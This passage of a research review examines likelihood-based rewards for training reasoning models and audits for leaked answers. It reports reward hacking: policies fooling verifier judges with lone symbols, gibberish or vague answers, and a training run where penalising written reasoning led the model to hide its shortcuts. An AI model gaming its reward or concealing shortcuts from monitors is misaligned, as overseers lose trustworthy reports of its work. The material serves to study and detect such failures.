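A delay of that length can still help. It gives other parts of the reward time to correct the policy before the scorer acquires the same bias, and gives researchers time to notice the problem and stop the run. The scorer is also fixed between updates, so the reward is more consistent than under self-scoring. But a lagged scorer will acquire almost all of a bias that lasts for thousands of steps.

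### The ablation in NOVER

To show why synchronisation was needed, *NOVER* removed parts of the method and plotted output length during training. The simplest version rewarded correct formatting and used a second reward based on the reference answer's perplexity under a scorer that never changed. With this version, the outputs sometimes grew into long, garbled text with broken formatting, and sometimes the traces shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the subject of the question.

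Adding synchronisation greatly reduced these failures, though the outputs still occasionally exploded. Stable training also needed an efficiency reward and a formatting rule. The efficiency reward was the share of other traces in the group that a trace beat on both perplexity and length. Under the formatting rule, badly formatted outputs earned nothing from either of the other rewards. Without synchronisation, these two changes let training recover from an explosion, but the explosions kept returning. The complete method ran for more than 200,000 steps without exploding or collapsing.

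These curves are fair evidence that synchronisation made output lengths more stable under this reward. They don't show how it affected accuracy, because *NOVER* reports no accuracy for the partial versions. *NOVER*'s explanation is that the policy drifts away from a frozen scorer and then exploits the mismatch. The paper doesn't measure that mismatch, though it could easily have compared the two models' probabilities on the same traces, as Wu and colleagues did.

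The reward formula suggests another cause for the explosions. *NOVER* divides the answer's average log-probability by a factor that grows with the length of the trace before converting it into perplexity:

P = exp(−average log-probability / (1 + log(trace length)))

The factor is meant to offset a length bias, but it also gives longer traces a better score for the same answer probability. With natural logarithms, an answer with an average log-probability of −1.0 per token has an adjusted perplexity of 1.35 after a 10-token trace and 1.13 after a 1,000-token trace. The shorter trace would need an average log-probability of −0.42 to match the longer one. A policy could therefore improve its score by adding filler, whichever model did the scoring. The efficiency reward counteracts this incentive, which may be why training was unstable without it.

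The formula penalises short traces, so it can't explain the collapses. The keywords suggest another possible cause. The reference answers in these datasets are often several sentences long, and naming the subject could make their vocabulary more likely without any reasoning. If so, a frozen scorer would keep rewarding keywords throughout training. Synchronisation might have helped by training the scorer to use full traces, but the length curves alone can't confirm that.

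### Why the results on freezing may not conflict

Frozen scorers worked in CIGPO, the clarification experiment and exam grading but failed in *NOVER*. The training runs were very different, though. The last column of the table below shows how much of the starting model would have remained in the scorer if each run had used *NOVER*'s update rule.

| Study | Starting model | Training steps | KL penalty weight | Starting weights left under the lagged rule |
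|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou | Instruction-tuned | 200 | 0.10 | 81% |
| *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* | Fine-tuned on sample conversations | Up to 300 | 0.08 | 73% |
| Wu and colleagues | Fine-tuned on graded answers | 200 or 500 | 0.02 | 81% or 59% |
| *NOVER* | Pretrained only | Up to 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.5% |

In the three studies where freezing worked, training was so short that a lagged scorer would still have been mostly the starting model. These studies therefore provide little evidence about how well a frozen scorer works over thousands of steps. Step counts aren't fully comparable between studies because batch sizes and learning rates differ, but a difference of ten times or more is hard to dismiss.

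The starting model may matter just as much. The frozen scorers that worked had already been trained to follow instructions or do the task. The one in *NOVER* had only general pretraining, so it may have scored structured reasoning poorly from the start. If so, some supervised training before copying the model could reduce the need for synchronisation.

The rest of the evidence doesn't favour fixed or live scorers either. In the self-certainty experiment, a fixed scorer failed within about 100 updates, so a fixed scorer isn't always safe even in short runs. In the clarification experiment, a live scorer failed within 300 steps. A lagged scorer might avoid both problems, or have a milder form of each.

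### Can a fixed answer make the policy a fair referee?

*NOVER* defends using a copy of the policy as the scorer by arguing that the model isn't "both athlete and referee". It claims that the scorer makes no judgement of its own because the reference answer is objective and the policy can't change it.

A fixed target answer stops the policy from swapping in an easier one, but it doesn't prevent scorer shift, because the scorer's weights still determine how close a trace appears to come to that answer.

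The experiments support this objection. In the clarification study, the frozen and live runs had identical reference answers, but their F1 scores differed by 0.19. In *NOVER*'s ablation, the reference answers stayed the same but the scorer was updated differently, and training, which had often collapsed, became much more stable. If a fixed answer were enough to guarantee a fair score, neither change to the scorer should have mattered so much.

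The argument is stronger as a comparison with judge models. *NOVER* tested two on WebInstruct, a set of questions from many subjects: a model trained to check answers to this dataset, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with either a lenient or a strict prompt. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Training method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 20.7 |
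| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.3 | 33.5 |
| Trained judge | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| Gemini, lenient prompt | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemini, strict prompt | Training failed | 21.6 |
| *NOVER* | 28.1 | 36.6 |

The policy learned to mislead the judges. It gave the lenient judge vague answers that sounded acceptable. With the trained judge, it wrote only the first steps of a calculation and prompted the judge to finish it, and the judge sometimes then marked the answer correct. The strict prompt stopped vague answers from passing but gave so few rewards that the smaller model couldn't learn.

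An answer-likelihood scorer prevents these tricks because it produces no verdict for the policy to influence. That advantage comes from the form of the reward and would apply equally to a frozen copy of the policy or an unrelated model. Judges don't always fail this badly, since the one in Zhou and colleagues' experiments nearly matched VeriFree. On WebInstruct, *NOVER* beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.8 points with the smaller model and 3.1 with the larger one.

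## Separate models as scorers

A frozen scorer starts with the same weights as the policy, so the two share knowledge, tendencies and mistakes. An unrelated model often makes different mistakes. Suppose a stock phrase adds 0.5 to the gain measured by the frozen scorer and 0.1 to the gain measured by an unrelated model, and the two gains are otherwise equal. If the reward is the lower of the two gains, the phrase would raise it by only 0.1.

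Scoring with a separate model also discourages the policy from using shorthand that only it can interpret. A frozen copy of the starting model discourages only shorthand that develops during training, because it can still interpret any that the starting model already used. An outside model might not be able to interpret that earlier shorthand, so it could discourage both kinds.

Separate scorers can also be used to compare policies. If one policy averages −0.8 and another −1.0 under self-scoring, the difference is weak evidence of which reasons better, because each score comes from a different model. A single outside scorer puts both policies on the same scale.

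A separate scorer avoids only some of the policy's blind spots. Language models in general tend to copy from their context, so a correct early guess would raise the answer's probability under almost any scorer.

The extra model also takes up memory, and it usually has a different tokenizer, so the software has to retokenize every trace before scoring it. Commercial models often don't provide the probabilities needed for a likelihood score. But the offline test of RLPR's scores suggested that the scorer may not need to be large.

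*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an example from chemistry, a training method called RTRL. It rewards a policy's chemical text according to how likely a separate, frozen "backward" model is to reconstruct the original input from that text.

### Likelihood scoring of mathematical text

Ranard's equation benchmark, from May 2026, does not train a policy, but it is the most careful study of separate likelihood scorers covered here. The test set has 1,363 equations from 138 recent physics and mathematics papers. Each equation is cut at an operator or relation sign in its middle third. The model under test, called the predictor, gets the first part of the equation and the 10,000 characters before the equation. It can reason privately before it writes a forecast of the rest.

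The scorer's prompt is much shorter. It contains the first part of the equation completed with the forecast, then the first part again, and the scorer computes the probability of the real ending. The prompt leaves out the predictor's private reasoning and the earlier pages of the paper, so anything useful the predictor found there can affect the score only through the forecast. As a training reward, this score would therefore shape the reasoning only indirectly.

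The score is the average log-probability per token, with any value below −2 raised to −2. Without this limit, a nearly correct forecast can score badly. If the forecast matches the real equation for several tokens, the scorer assigns a very high probability to the forecast's next token, so a harmless difference at that point lowers the average sharply. In a toy case, the real ending was "X + A + B" and the forecast was "X + B + A". The raw average was −0.71 and the limited average was −0.41. With no forecast, they were −3.31 and −1.54.

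Almost any relevant text helps a scorer, so a baseline with no forecast would be too easy to beat. Ranard's main baseline gives the scorer text from just before the equation, about as long as a forecast could be. A predictor that copied nearby context would therefore gain roughly nothing over this baseline. The table shows by how much some forecasts beat it.

| Predictor | Qwen3-8B as scorer | Kimi K2.6 as scorer |
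|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.201 | 0.170 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium effort | 0.184 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, high effort | 0.108 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, low effort | 0.080 | 0.049 |

The standard errors are about 0.006. The scorers come from different companies, and Kimi has over a hundred times as many parameters as the Qwen scorer, yet they rank all nine predictor settings in the same order. This is good evidence that the ranking isn't specific to one scorer. The ranking holds only on average. With the Qwen scorer, GPT-5.5's high-effort forecasts scored above its medium-effort ones on 39% of the equations.

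The limit on token scores matters most for weak predictors. Without it, the Qwen scorer rated GPT-5.4 nano's high-effort forecasts slightly below the baseline (−0.048).

Ranard also tested stronger shortcuts. One gave the scorer three times as much context. Another fine-tuned the Qwen scorer on other papers to predict equations from context alone. The fine-tuning stands in for text that prepares a scorer for equations in general without forecasting a particular one. It should help at least as much as any short text could, because it changes the scorer's weights directly.

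| What the scorer receives | Gain over an empty forecast |
|---|---|
| Nearby context, same length | 0.096 |
| Nearby context, triple length | 0.164 |
| Context only, with the fine-tuned scorer | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.5's high-effort forecast | 0.298 |
| The real ending | 0.569 |

Triple-length context with no forecast produced more than half of the forecast's gain, so the choice of baseline matters a lot. The fine-tuned control covers 220 equations, while the other rows cover 731. On those 220, GPT-5.5's forecasts beat the control by 0.082 (standard error 0.013). GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts didn't beat the control, so their smaller gains could come from generic preparation.

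These controls don't cover real forecasts with added text tailored to the scorer, or strange strings that exploit one particular model. Ranard acknowledges both gaps and says that testing them would require optimising the text against the scorer. The benchmark therefore supports using separate scorers to compare models that have never trained against them, which is easier than supplying a training reward.

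Longer targets were harder. On 661 passages of mixed prose and mathematics, forecasts still helped, but mostly with the first part of each passage. The results also depended more on the choice of scorer.

### Reasoning that a weaker model can't use

If the scorer is weaker than the policy, it may give a sound trace a low score because it can't follow the argument. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how well weak models can use strong models' reasoning. They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 models on mathematics, science and logic questions. Two small models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, then tried to finish each problem from longer and longer portions of a trace. The researchers ranked each model's traces by the small models' average accuracy across all the portions.

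The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and how much its traces helped. They take this as a sign that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but is opaque to weak ones.

That conclusion is too broad. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 ranked third and fourth in accuracy, and first and third in how much they helped the small models. The correlation calculated from the 12 overall rankings alone is only about −0.17. The results do clearly show that a trace can lead the model that wrote it to the right answer and still be of little use to a weaker model.

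The rankings changed little when the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reader, or when they used only the parts of the traces before the correct answer appeared. Helpful traces also tended to be long (a correlation of 0.68), so a policy trained against a weak scorer might learn to spell out more steps. This could make its reasoning easier to check, but would also make it slower and more expensive.

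In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave ten models the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning on problems that each of the ten had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the math problems that were hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%. Scores on coding problems reached 47.3%, but they found that most of the guiding text already contained the answer.

Unfamiliar style doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Qwen3-1.7B gained no more from Qwen3-235B, one of the models whose outputs it had learned from, than from other guides.

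Scoring an answer is easier than finishing a solution because the scorer only has to identify where a trace leads. The limit on the scorer's ability is therefore likely to matter most for step gains. An early step might contain the key idea but earn almost nothing because the scorer can't infer what follows from it.

### How much help arrives only with the answer

*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) measured when a trace becomes useful to another model. Three stronger models wrote traces, and four weaker ones read them in ten cumulative portions. After each portion, the reader either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning first. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers; MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test; and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers have many parts.

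On AIME, the readers solved between 16% and 46% of the problems alone, but with a full trace they came within 0.2 percentage points, on average, of the model that wrote it. A much weaker model can therefore recover the answer from a finished trace, perhaps without following the reasoning.

The timing suggests that readers who had to answer immediately were mostly copying. On AIME, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the portion of the trace that stated the answer. When readers could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that portion. Both figures cover only cases in which the trace's author was right and the reader was right at least once.

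A likelihood scorer is much more like the reader that must answer immediately, because it assigns the answer a probability without reasoning first. On problems like AIME's, most of the gain in a separate scorer's probability for the answer would probably come at the step that states it, even if earlier steps contained most of the reasoning. The effect might be milder than 94.5% suggests, since the answer's probability can rise well before it becomes the reader's first choice.

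The measurement is also coarse. Each portion is a tenth of the trace, so the last line of the derivation may fall in the same portion as the answer. The software looked for the correct number anywhere in the text, so it could have counted a coincidental match in an intermediate calculation.

The other two tests gave different results. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct immediate answers came before the answer appeared in the trace, largely because the readers already knew some of the material or could eliminate options. On ZebraLogic the figure was 40.1%, but by the time readers first got a whole puzzle right, the trace already contained 83% of the answer's parts on average. When readers could continue reasoning, they needed only 38% of the parts.

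Letting a scorer reason before it computes the answer's probability would give more credit to early steps. But it would also make scoring much slower, and some of that credit would be due to the scorer's own reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues also give evidence that different models can make the same mistake. They tried stopping each AIME trace as soon as all four readers gave the same immediate answer. Accuracy was 11.9 points below that of the models that wrote the traces, so the readers often agreed on a wrong answer. The readers came from three model families, but they all read the same unfinished argument. Combining several separate scorers would reduce errors specific to one scorer, but not errors that result from the text they all read.

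### Can a second model verify the reasoning?

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (April 2026) test whether a trace is clear enough to determine an answer by itself. They first delete exact copies of the policy's answer from the trace. GPT-4o-mini then infers the answer twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question together. The trace scores 1 for *sufficiency of reasoning* if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

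The score doesn't depend on the reference answer, so a clear argument for a wrong answer can get the highest score. It compares written answers instead of probabilities because GPT-4o-mini's provider doesn't give access to the model's full output probabilities.

A second measure, *causal importance of reasoning*, uses the policy's own probabilities. It cuts the trace short at each token and measures the difference between the probability of the policy's answer at that point and its probability after the full trace. A result near zero means the policy had effectively settled on its answer before it started reasoning.

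Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding only the final answer. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks and causal importance fell on 19. On tasks where both ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly did better than the reasoning model by about 5 percentage points. On the other tasks, the reasoning model did better by about 18 points. A Llama model's reasoning on one logic puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

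Sufficiency did rise on the hardest MATH problems, from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56. Across the 40 tasks, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

The team then added the sufficiency score to the training reward. Sufficiency rose, accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward, and causal importance generally improved. A policy could game this reward by copying the question into its trace, which would make the second model's two prompts nearly equivalent. The team therefore rescored the traces after also deleting any paraphrases of the question. The improvement remained, which is fairly strong evidence that the reasoning had become easier to follow.

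Deleting exact copies of an answer leaves other forms of it in place, such as "1.6" for 8/5. The team couldn't afford to repeat the sufficiency runs because each trace required paid calls to an outside model. They did rescore existing traces with GPT-4.1-mini, and the changes in sufficiency during training correlated at 0.97 with the original changes. But both verifiers come from OpenAI, so they may well make the same mistakes.

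### A separate verifier that the policy learned to fool

A scorer that is separate from the policy can still be gamed. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (May 2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. A program checked each answer against the reference, and a second model rechecked the answers that the program rejected, reasoning in writing before it gave a verdict. In one run the second model was an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model, and in another it was a copy of that model fine-tuned for checking answers.

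On a fixed test set, the fine-tuned verifier accepted 62% of the correct answers that the program had rejected, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

During training, however, the policy learned to fool the scorer by answering with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions as an independent reference. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's grades, which later fell steeply as training collapsed.

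The run with the untrained verifier showed no such gap. Its best checkpoint averaged 57.3% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6% for the fine-tuned verifier and 55.0% for the program alone.

This doesn't mean the untrained verifier was robust. Huang and colleagues tried fixed tricks on several verifiers and recorded how often each trick got a wrong answer accepted, as a percentage:

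| Verifier | Misleading opening | Lone symbol | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 1.5 billion parameters | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.8 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 35.0 | 29.5 | 10.6 |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

They suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the untrained verifier's weaknesses. If so, a verifier that appears safe in one run could fail with a better policy or longer training.

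xVerify gives its verdict directly, without writing any reasoning first. In a further training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's. The researchers argue that written reasoning gives the policy more to manipulate, because a misleading answer can send the verifier's argument off course before it reaches a verdict. xVerify also differs in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

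### Why verdicts and likelihoods fail differently

A judge takes the policy's answer in its prompt and outputs a word such as "correct", so the policy can earn the reward by writing anything that makes that word more likely. A likelihood scorer instead measures how likely the reference answer is, and the policy's final answer does not affect the score. If the reference is 8/5, telling the scorer that the solution is correct does little to make "8/5" more likely.

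The same design has weaknesses that a competent judge wouldn't have. A trace can raise the probability of the reference answer "8/5" by mentioning it as one of several options, even if the policy then gives a different answer. A judge that compares the final answer with the reference should reject that attempt. It should also accept "1.6", which equals 8/5 but which a likelihood scorer may penalise for its form.

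| What the policy writes | Judge | Likelihood scorer |
|---|---|---|
| A lone brace as its answer | May accept it | No direct effect, because the software discards the answer |
| "This solution is correct" | May accept it | Probably little effect |
| "It could be 8/5, 5/8 or 3", then answers 3 | Should reject it | May raise the reward |
| Sound working that ends in 1.6 | Should accept it | May give a low reward |

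It is less clear whether gibberish would fool a likelihood scorer. It fooled the judges by triggering a false verdict, and there is no obvious reason it would make a particular fraction more likely. But a policy trained long enough against one fixed scorer might find meaningless text that raises the scorer's probabilities for many answers. Ranard's controls don't test for such text, and neither do the verifier experiments, which used no likelihood reward.

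## Reward rules and audits for leaked answers

A leaked answer can earn credit no matter which model scores it. Preventing this requires either a different reward rule, such as one that subtracts the score a shortcut would have earned, or an audit of the traces outside training.

### Subtracting the score under random documents

IG-Search, which Liang and colleagues published in April 2026, rewards a search agent for finding documents that help more than random ones would. The gain for search t is

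IGₜ = ℓ(answer | history, query, documents, summary) − average of ℓ(answer | history, query, random documents, random summary)

ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the history is everything before the search, and the summary is the agent's own digest of what it found. The average over comparison contexts uses three contexts, each of which replaces the original documents and summary with those from a search for another question in the same training batch. The replacements are about as long as the originals but unrelated to the question.

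This rule works well against guesses that the agent makes before it searches. Such a guess appears in both the real context and the comparison contexts, so it raises both scores and its effect mostly cancels. Suppose the answer's log-probability is −0.2 with the right documents and −2.6 with random ones, a gain of 2.4. If the agent had already guessed correctly, the scores might be −0.1 and −0.2, a gain of only 0.1. The agent gets no reward for the guess, but it also loses nearly all the credit for a good search.

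An answer that the agent guesses in its summary raises the gain even if it appears nowhere else, because the comparison contexts replace the summary. A separate part of the reward also encourages guessing, because it rewards the agent when the summary contains the reference answer. An agent could sometimes earn that reward by listing several candidates. Liang and colleagues also tried keeping the agent's summary in the comparison contexts and replacing only the documents. Average accuracy was 0.428 instead of 0.430, so closing this loophole would apparently reduce accuracy very little.

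### Crediting only the query

The gain changes the advantage of the tokens in the search query and no others:

token's advantage = trace's advantage + 0.3 × gain / number of tokens in the query

A gain of 2.0 adds 0.6 in total, divided among the query's tokens, whether there are 8 or 16. Without the division, every token would receive the full 0.6, for a total of 4.8 with 8 tokens and 9.6 with 16. When Liang and colleagues removed the division, the policy learned to write abnormally long queries.

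Before using the gain, the software also sets values between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, shrinks values below −0.5 to a tenth of their size, and lets values above 3 grow only logarithmically. The table shows how each choice affected a 3-billion-parameter model's exact-match accuracy, averaged over seven question-answering datasets.

| Version | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.430 |
| Credit for reasoning tokens as well as the query | 0.422 |
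| No limit on large gains | 0.420 |
| Small gains count | 0.416 |
| Credit for every token in the trace | 0.413 |
| No division by query length | 0.408 |
| No gain reward | 0.403 |
| Negative gains at full strength | 0.391 |

The full method's average had a standard deviation of 0.005 across three runs, so the smallest differences mean little. But penalising bad searches at full strength was worse than using no gain reward. Early in training, clumsy queries received large penalties, which the policy could avoid by searching less. It went from several searches on some questions to about one search per question, while the full method settled at about 1.85. This is similar to how other policies stopped reasoning when their traces lowered the score.

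The comparison context matters as much as the reward itself. Replacing the random documents with an empty context gave an accuracy of 0.403, no better than without the gain. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the shorter text, which changes the score by itself. Using the search engine's lowest-ranked results gave 0.414, probably because those documents were still partly relevant.

### Whether a rising gain means better searches

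Over 200 updates, the average gain rose from about 0.15 to 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It rose from 0.45 to 0.92 for first searches and from near zero to 0.32 for second searches. Liang and colleagues argue that the increase was not reward hacking, because a policy that inflated every gain uniformly would make the curves for first, second and third searches converge, and the curves stayed apart.

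Curves that stay apart don't rule out inflation, because adding the same amount to every curve would leave the distances between them unchanged.

Scorer shift is a bigger problem because the policy was also the scorer. Training probably made it better at picking answers out of documents. The random documents can't correct for this because they usually don't contain the answer.

Other evidence suggests that the searches did improve. IG-Search retrieved documents containing the reference answer more often than two methods without the gain reward, and its answers were more accurate. Neither measurement depends on the policy's probabilities. But they don't show how much of the 0.46 rise came from better searches and how much came from the policy giving higher scores to searches of the same quality.

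### Subtracting the best shortcut

*Dr. Free*, from September 2026, trains a model to write questions that require combining several documents, which then serve as training data for a search agent. Its reward subtracts the highest score that any of several shortcuts achieves. An earlier system, Dr. Zero, rewarded questions for being difficult. *Dr. Free* audited Dr. Zero with two base models and found that it had written over 80% of its supposedly multi-document questions without searching. The answer to most of them was already in the passage it started from.

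*Dr. Free* scores the answer with all the supporting passages, then again with each shortcut. The example below uses invented numbers.

| What the scorer sees with the question | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| All supporting passages | −0.3 |
| Nothing | −4.0 |
| The starting passage | −3.2 |
| Results of a single search | −2.5 |
| First supporting passage alone | −3.0 |
| Second supporting passage alone | −0.5 |

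Subtracting the score with no passages would give a gain of 3.7, and subtracting the five shortcuts' average score would give 2.3. The gain over the best shortcut is only 0.2, because the second passage almost reveals the answer by itself.

Negative gains count as zero, and a smooth cap keeps the reward below 3. A question earns the gain reward only if it doesn't reveal the answer and the answer appears in a supporting passage other than the starting one. The scorer stays fixed within each round of training, and the latest version of the search agent replaces it for the next round, so the scorer lags behind the agent.

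Across five base models, agents trained this way scored 1.7 to 9.5 points higher than Dr. Zero's on multi-document questions. *Dr. Free* also gives the question writer ready-made chains of linked facts, so the reward does not account for all of the gain.

The same rule would be hard to apply to reasoning. Subtracting the score after the most revealing single step would remove the reward for "Probably the Danube", but it would also remove the reward for a sound derivation, which ends with a step that states the answer. A policy can't avoid this the way a question writer can avoid questions that one passage answers, because it has to reach a conclusion.

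### Penalising a sharp drop in perplexity

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, from April 2026, trains a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions so that other models can solve them more easily. The rewriter earns 1 if the solver then answers correctly. It doesn't see the reference answer, but it can often work the answer out, and it could earn the reward by slipping it into the question. A penalty therefore applies when

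perplexity(answer | original question) / perplexity(answer | rewritten question) > threshold

A judge model computes each perplexity in a single pass, which takes less compute than generating a written verdict. The ratio is the exponential of the gain in average log-probability, so the penalty is in effect an answer-likelihood reward with its sign reversed above a limit. The Danube trace's total gain of 2.9 gives a ratio of about 18, so a threshold of 10 would penalise it even though its derivation is sound.

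The penalty suits rewritten questions better than traces, because a rewritten question should clarify the problem without solving it. The penalty is also all-or-nothing, so with a threshold of 10, a hint that raised a one-token answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.45 would not be penalized.

Without the penalty, validation accuracy rose quickly and later declined, which the paper attributes to leaked answers. Removing the penalty lowered final accuracy on two mathematics tests by 0.6 to 2.2 points for solvers with 0.6, 8 and 72 billion parameters. The penalty seems to help, but accuracy doesn't measure how many rewritten questions contained the answer.

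### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

Penalising what a model writes can change its wording more than its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from the company's production models, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

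Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, about 46 of the resulting 126 would be silent. By this rough estimate, silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026) give this result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

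A rule that deducted reward for stating the answer early might have a similar effect. The policy could still settle on a guess without writing it down. An answer-likelihood reward offers some protection against this, because a hidden guess raises the score only if the scorer can infer it from the text.

Self-scoring weakens this protection. The policy might learn to use a harmless-looking phrase as a cue for a particular kind of answer and, because it is also the scorer, to respond to that cue. A filter that searched for the answer's words would miss the phrase. This is speculative, since Google's run penalized shortcuts rather than prohibiting early answers.

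### TRACE and the timing of the reward

An audit can avoid this problem if training never uses its result. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* introduces TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which measures how early in a trace the model could already have earned its reward. The software cuts the trace short at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward for those answers. On mathematics problems it samples five answers at each cut. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the trace kept, as in this invented example:

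| Trace | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a shortcut | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Works out the answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.28 |

The researchers tested TRACE on models they had trained on deliberately flawed tasks. In one mathematics version, the problem's ID number was the answer, and in another, the checker accepted any negative number. To identify responses that relied on the ID, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. TRACE flags a response that scores above the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

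The alternative was to have a much larger model read the traces for signs of cheating. The table gives F1 scores for detecting shortcuts by a 3-billion-parameter model whose training problems contained the answer. F1 combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Task | TRACE | Larger model reading the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
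| Programming | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

TRACE also exceeded 0.8 when only about a quarter of the mathematics problems contained the answer. In another test, the researchers grouped responses by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups. The model correctly identified the problem IDs as the flaw.

Methods that reward step gains score the reference answer after every step, so they already compute something very close to a TRACE curve. Plotting those scores would take almost no extra work. The curve would rise early for a policy that guessed at the start and kept that guess.

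If a question is easy enough for a model to answer without any written steps, TRACE gives the model a high score however honest its trace is. Multiple-choice questions and overthinking, where a model continues writing long after it has the answer, cause the same problem. The researchers suggest measuring how much training raises TRACE scores on questions known to be free of flaws, then adjusting the threshold.

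Easy questions may become a bigger problem as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models with lower perplexity, and models with some changes in architecture, reason better without written steps. Such models would have more correct answers available before the trace begins.

TRACE can miss shortcuts too. If the model already used them before training, the threshold will be too high. One 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped writing reasoning on programming tasks once it had learned to exploit the checker, so TRACE had no reasoning to cut. The audit would be equally useless for the traces that shrank to almost nothing under likelihood rewards.

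An auditor could adapt the wrong-ID test to check suspicious traces, though it is untested for this purpose. The auditor would replace an early guess with a plausible wrong answer and let the policy finish the trace. If the final answer matched the planted mistake, the later reasoning probably wasn't checking the guess, whereas a recovery would suggest that it probably was. This would help distinguish unsupported guesses from quick first attempts, which a high answer-first rate doesn't do.

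The researchers expect that subtracting the TRACE score from the reward would teach models to use shortcuts that work only at the end of the trace, but they didn't test this.

### The hidden-anchor audit

Another kind of audit compares the reward with a measure of accuracy that training never uses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. The model wrote several answers to each question, judged them without seeing the reference answer, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. A separate program checked its answers to test questions against the references. Zhou calls this check a *hidden anchor* because the judge never saw it and it did not affect training.

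The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 during training, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The gap between them therefore grew from 0.51 to 0.74. It has a simple formula:

gap = (share of wrong answers × rate of accepting them) − (share of right answers × rate of rejecting them)

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which here was about 0.80. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by using an answer format that suppressed reasoning. When the models could reason in writing, accuracy before training was 0.76 to 0.88, and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13.

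The same model wrote and judged the answers, so the pass rate could have risen because the judge became more lenient or because the answers became more convincing. To tell which, Zhou had the original judge, frozen before training, rescore saved answers to 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later wrong ones. The answers had become more convincing, and judges from other model families also accepted many of them. A run that rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's verdicts did not inflate the pass rate this way.

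Zhou also found that telling the judge to recompute the solution still left it accepting 72% of the wrong answers, but making it write down its own answer before comparing it with the one being judged reduced this to 1.2%. This fix depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. The 4-billion-parameter judge could solve 93% of these questions, but the same rule made a weaker judge slightly worse at selecting programs that passed their tests.

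The judge had no reference answer, so these rates don't carry over to answer-likelihood rewards, but the audit does. Researchers could plot average reward next to exact-match accuracy on held-out questions. This plot could have revealed the hedging in the Meta comparison, provided it showed sampled accuracy.

A hidden anchor checks only the answer, not the reasoning, so it counts a lucky guess as a success. VeriFree's reward already tracks the policy's own accuracy, so a policy that had learned to guess well might show no gap between its reward and the accuracy measured by the anchor.

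### Rescoring saved traces with one fixed model

Researchers could use a frozen judge like Zhou's to check a self-scored likelihood reward. They would save a batch of traces at regular intervals and score every batch with one fixed model. To measure scorer shift, they would also score the first batch with each saved version of the policy. This extends the earlier split between traces and scorer from two checkpoints to a whole run.

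The table shows what this might look like for IG-Search. Only the 0.15 and 0.61 in the first row are real measurements.

| Average gain per search | Step 1 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
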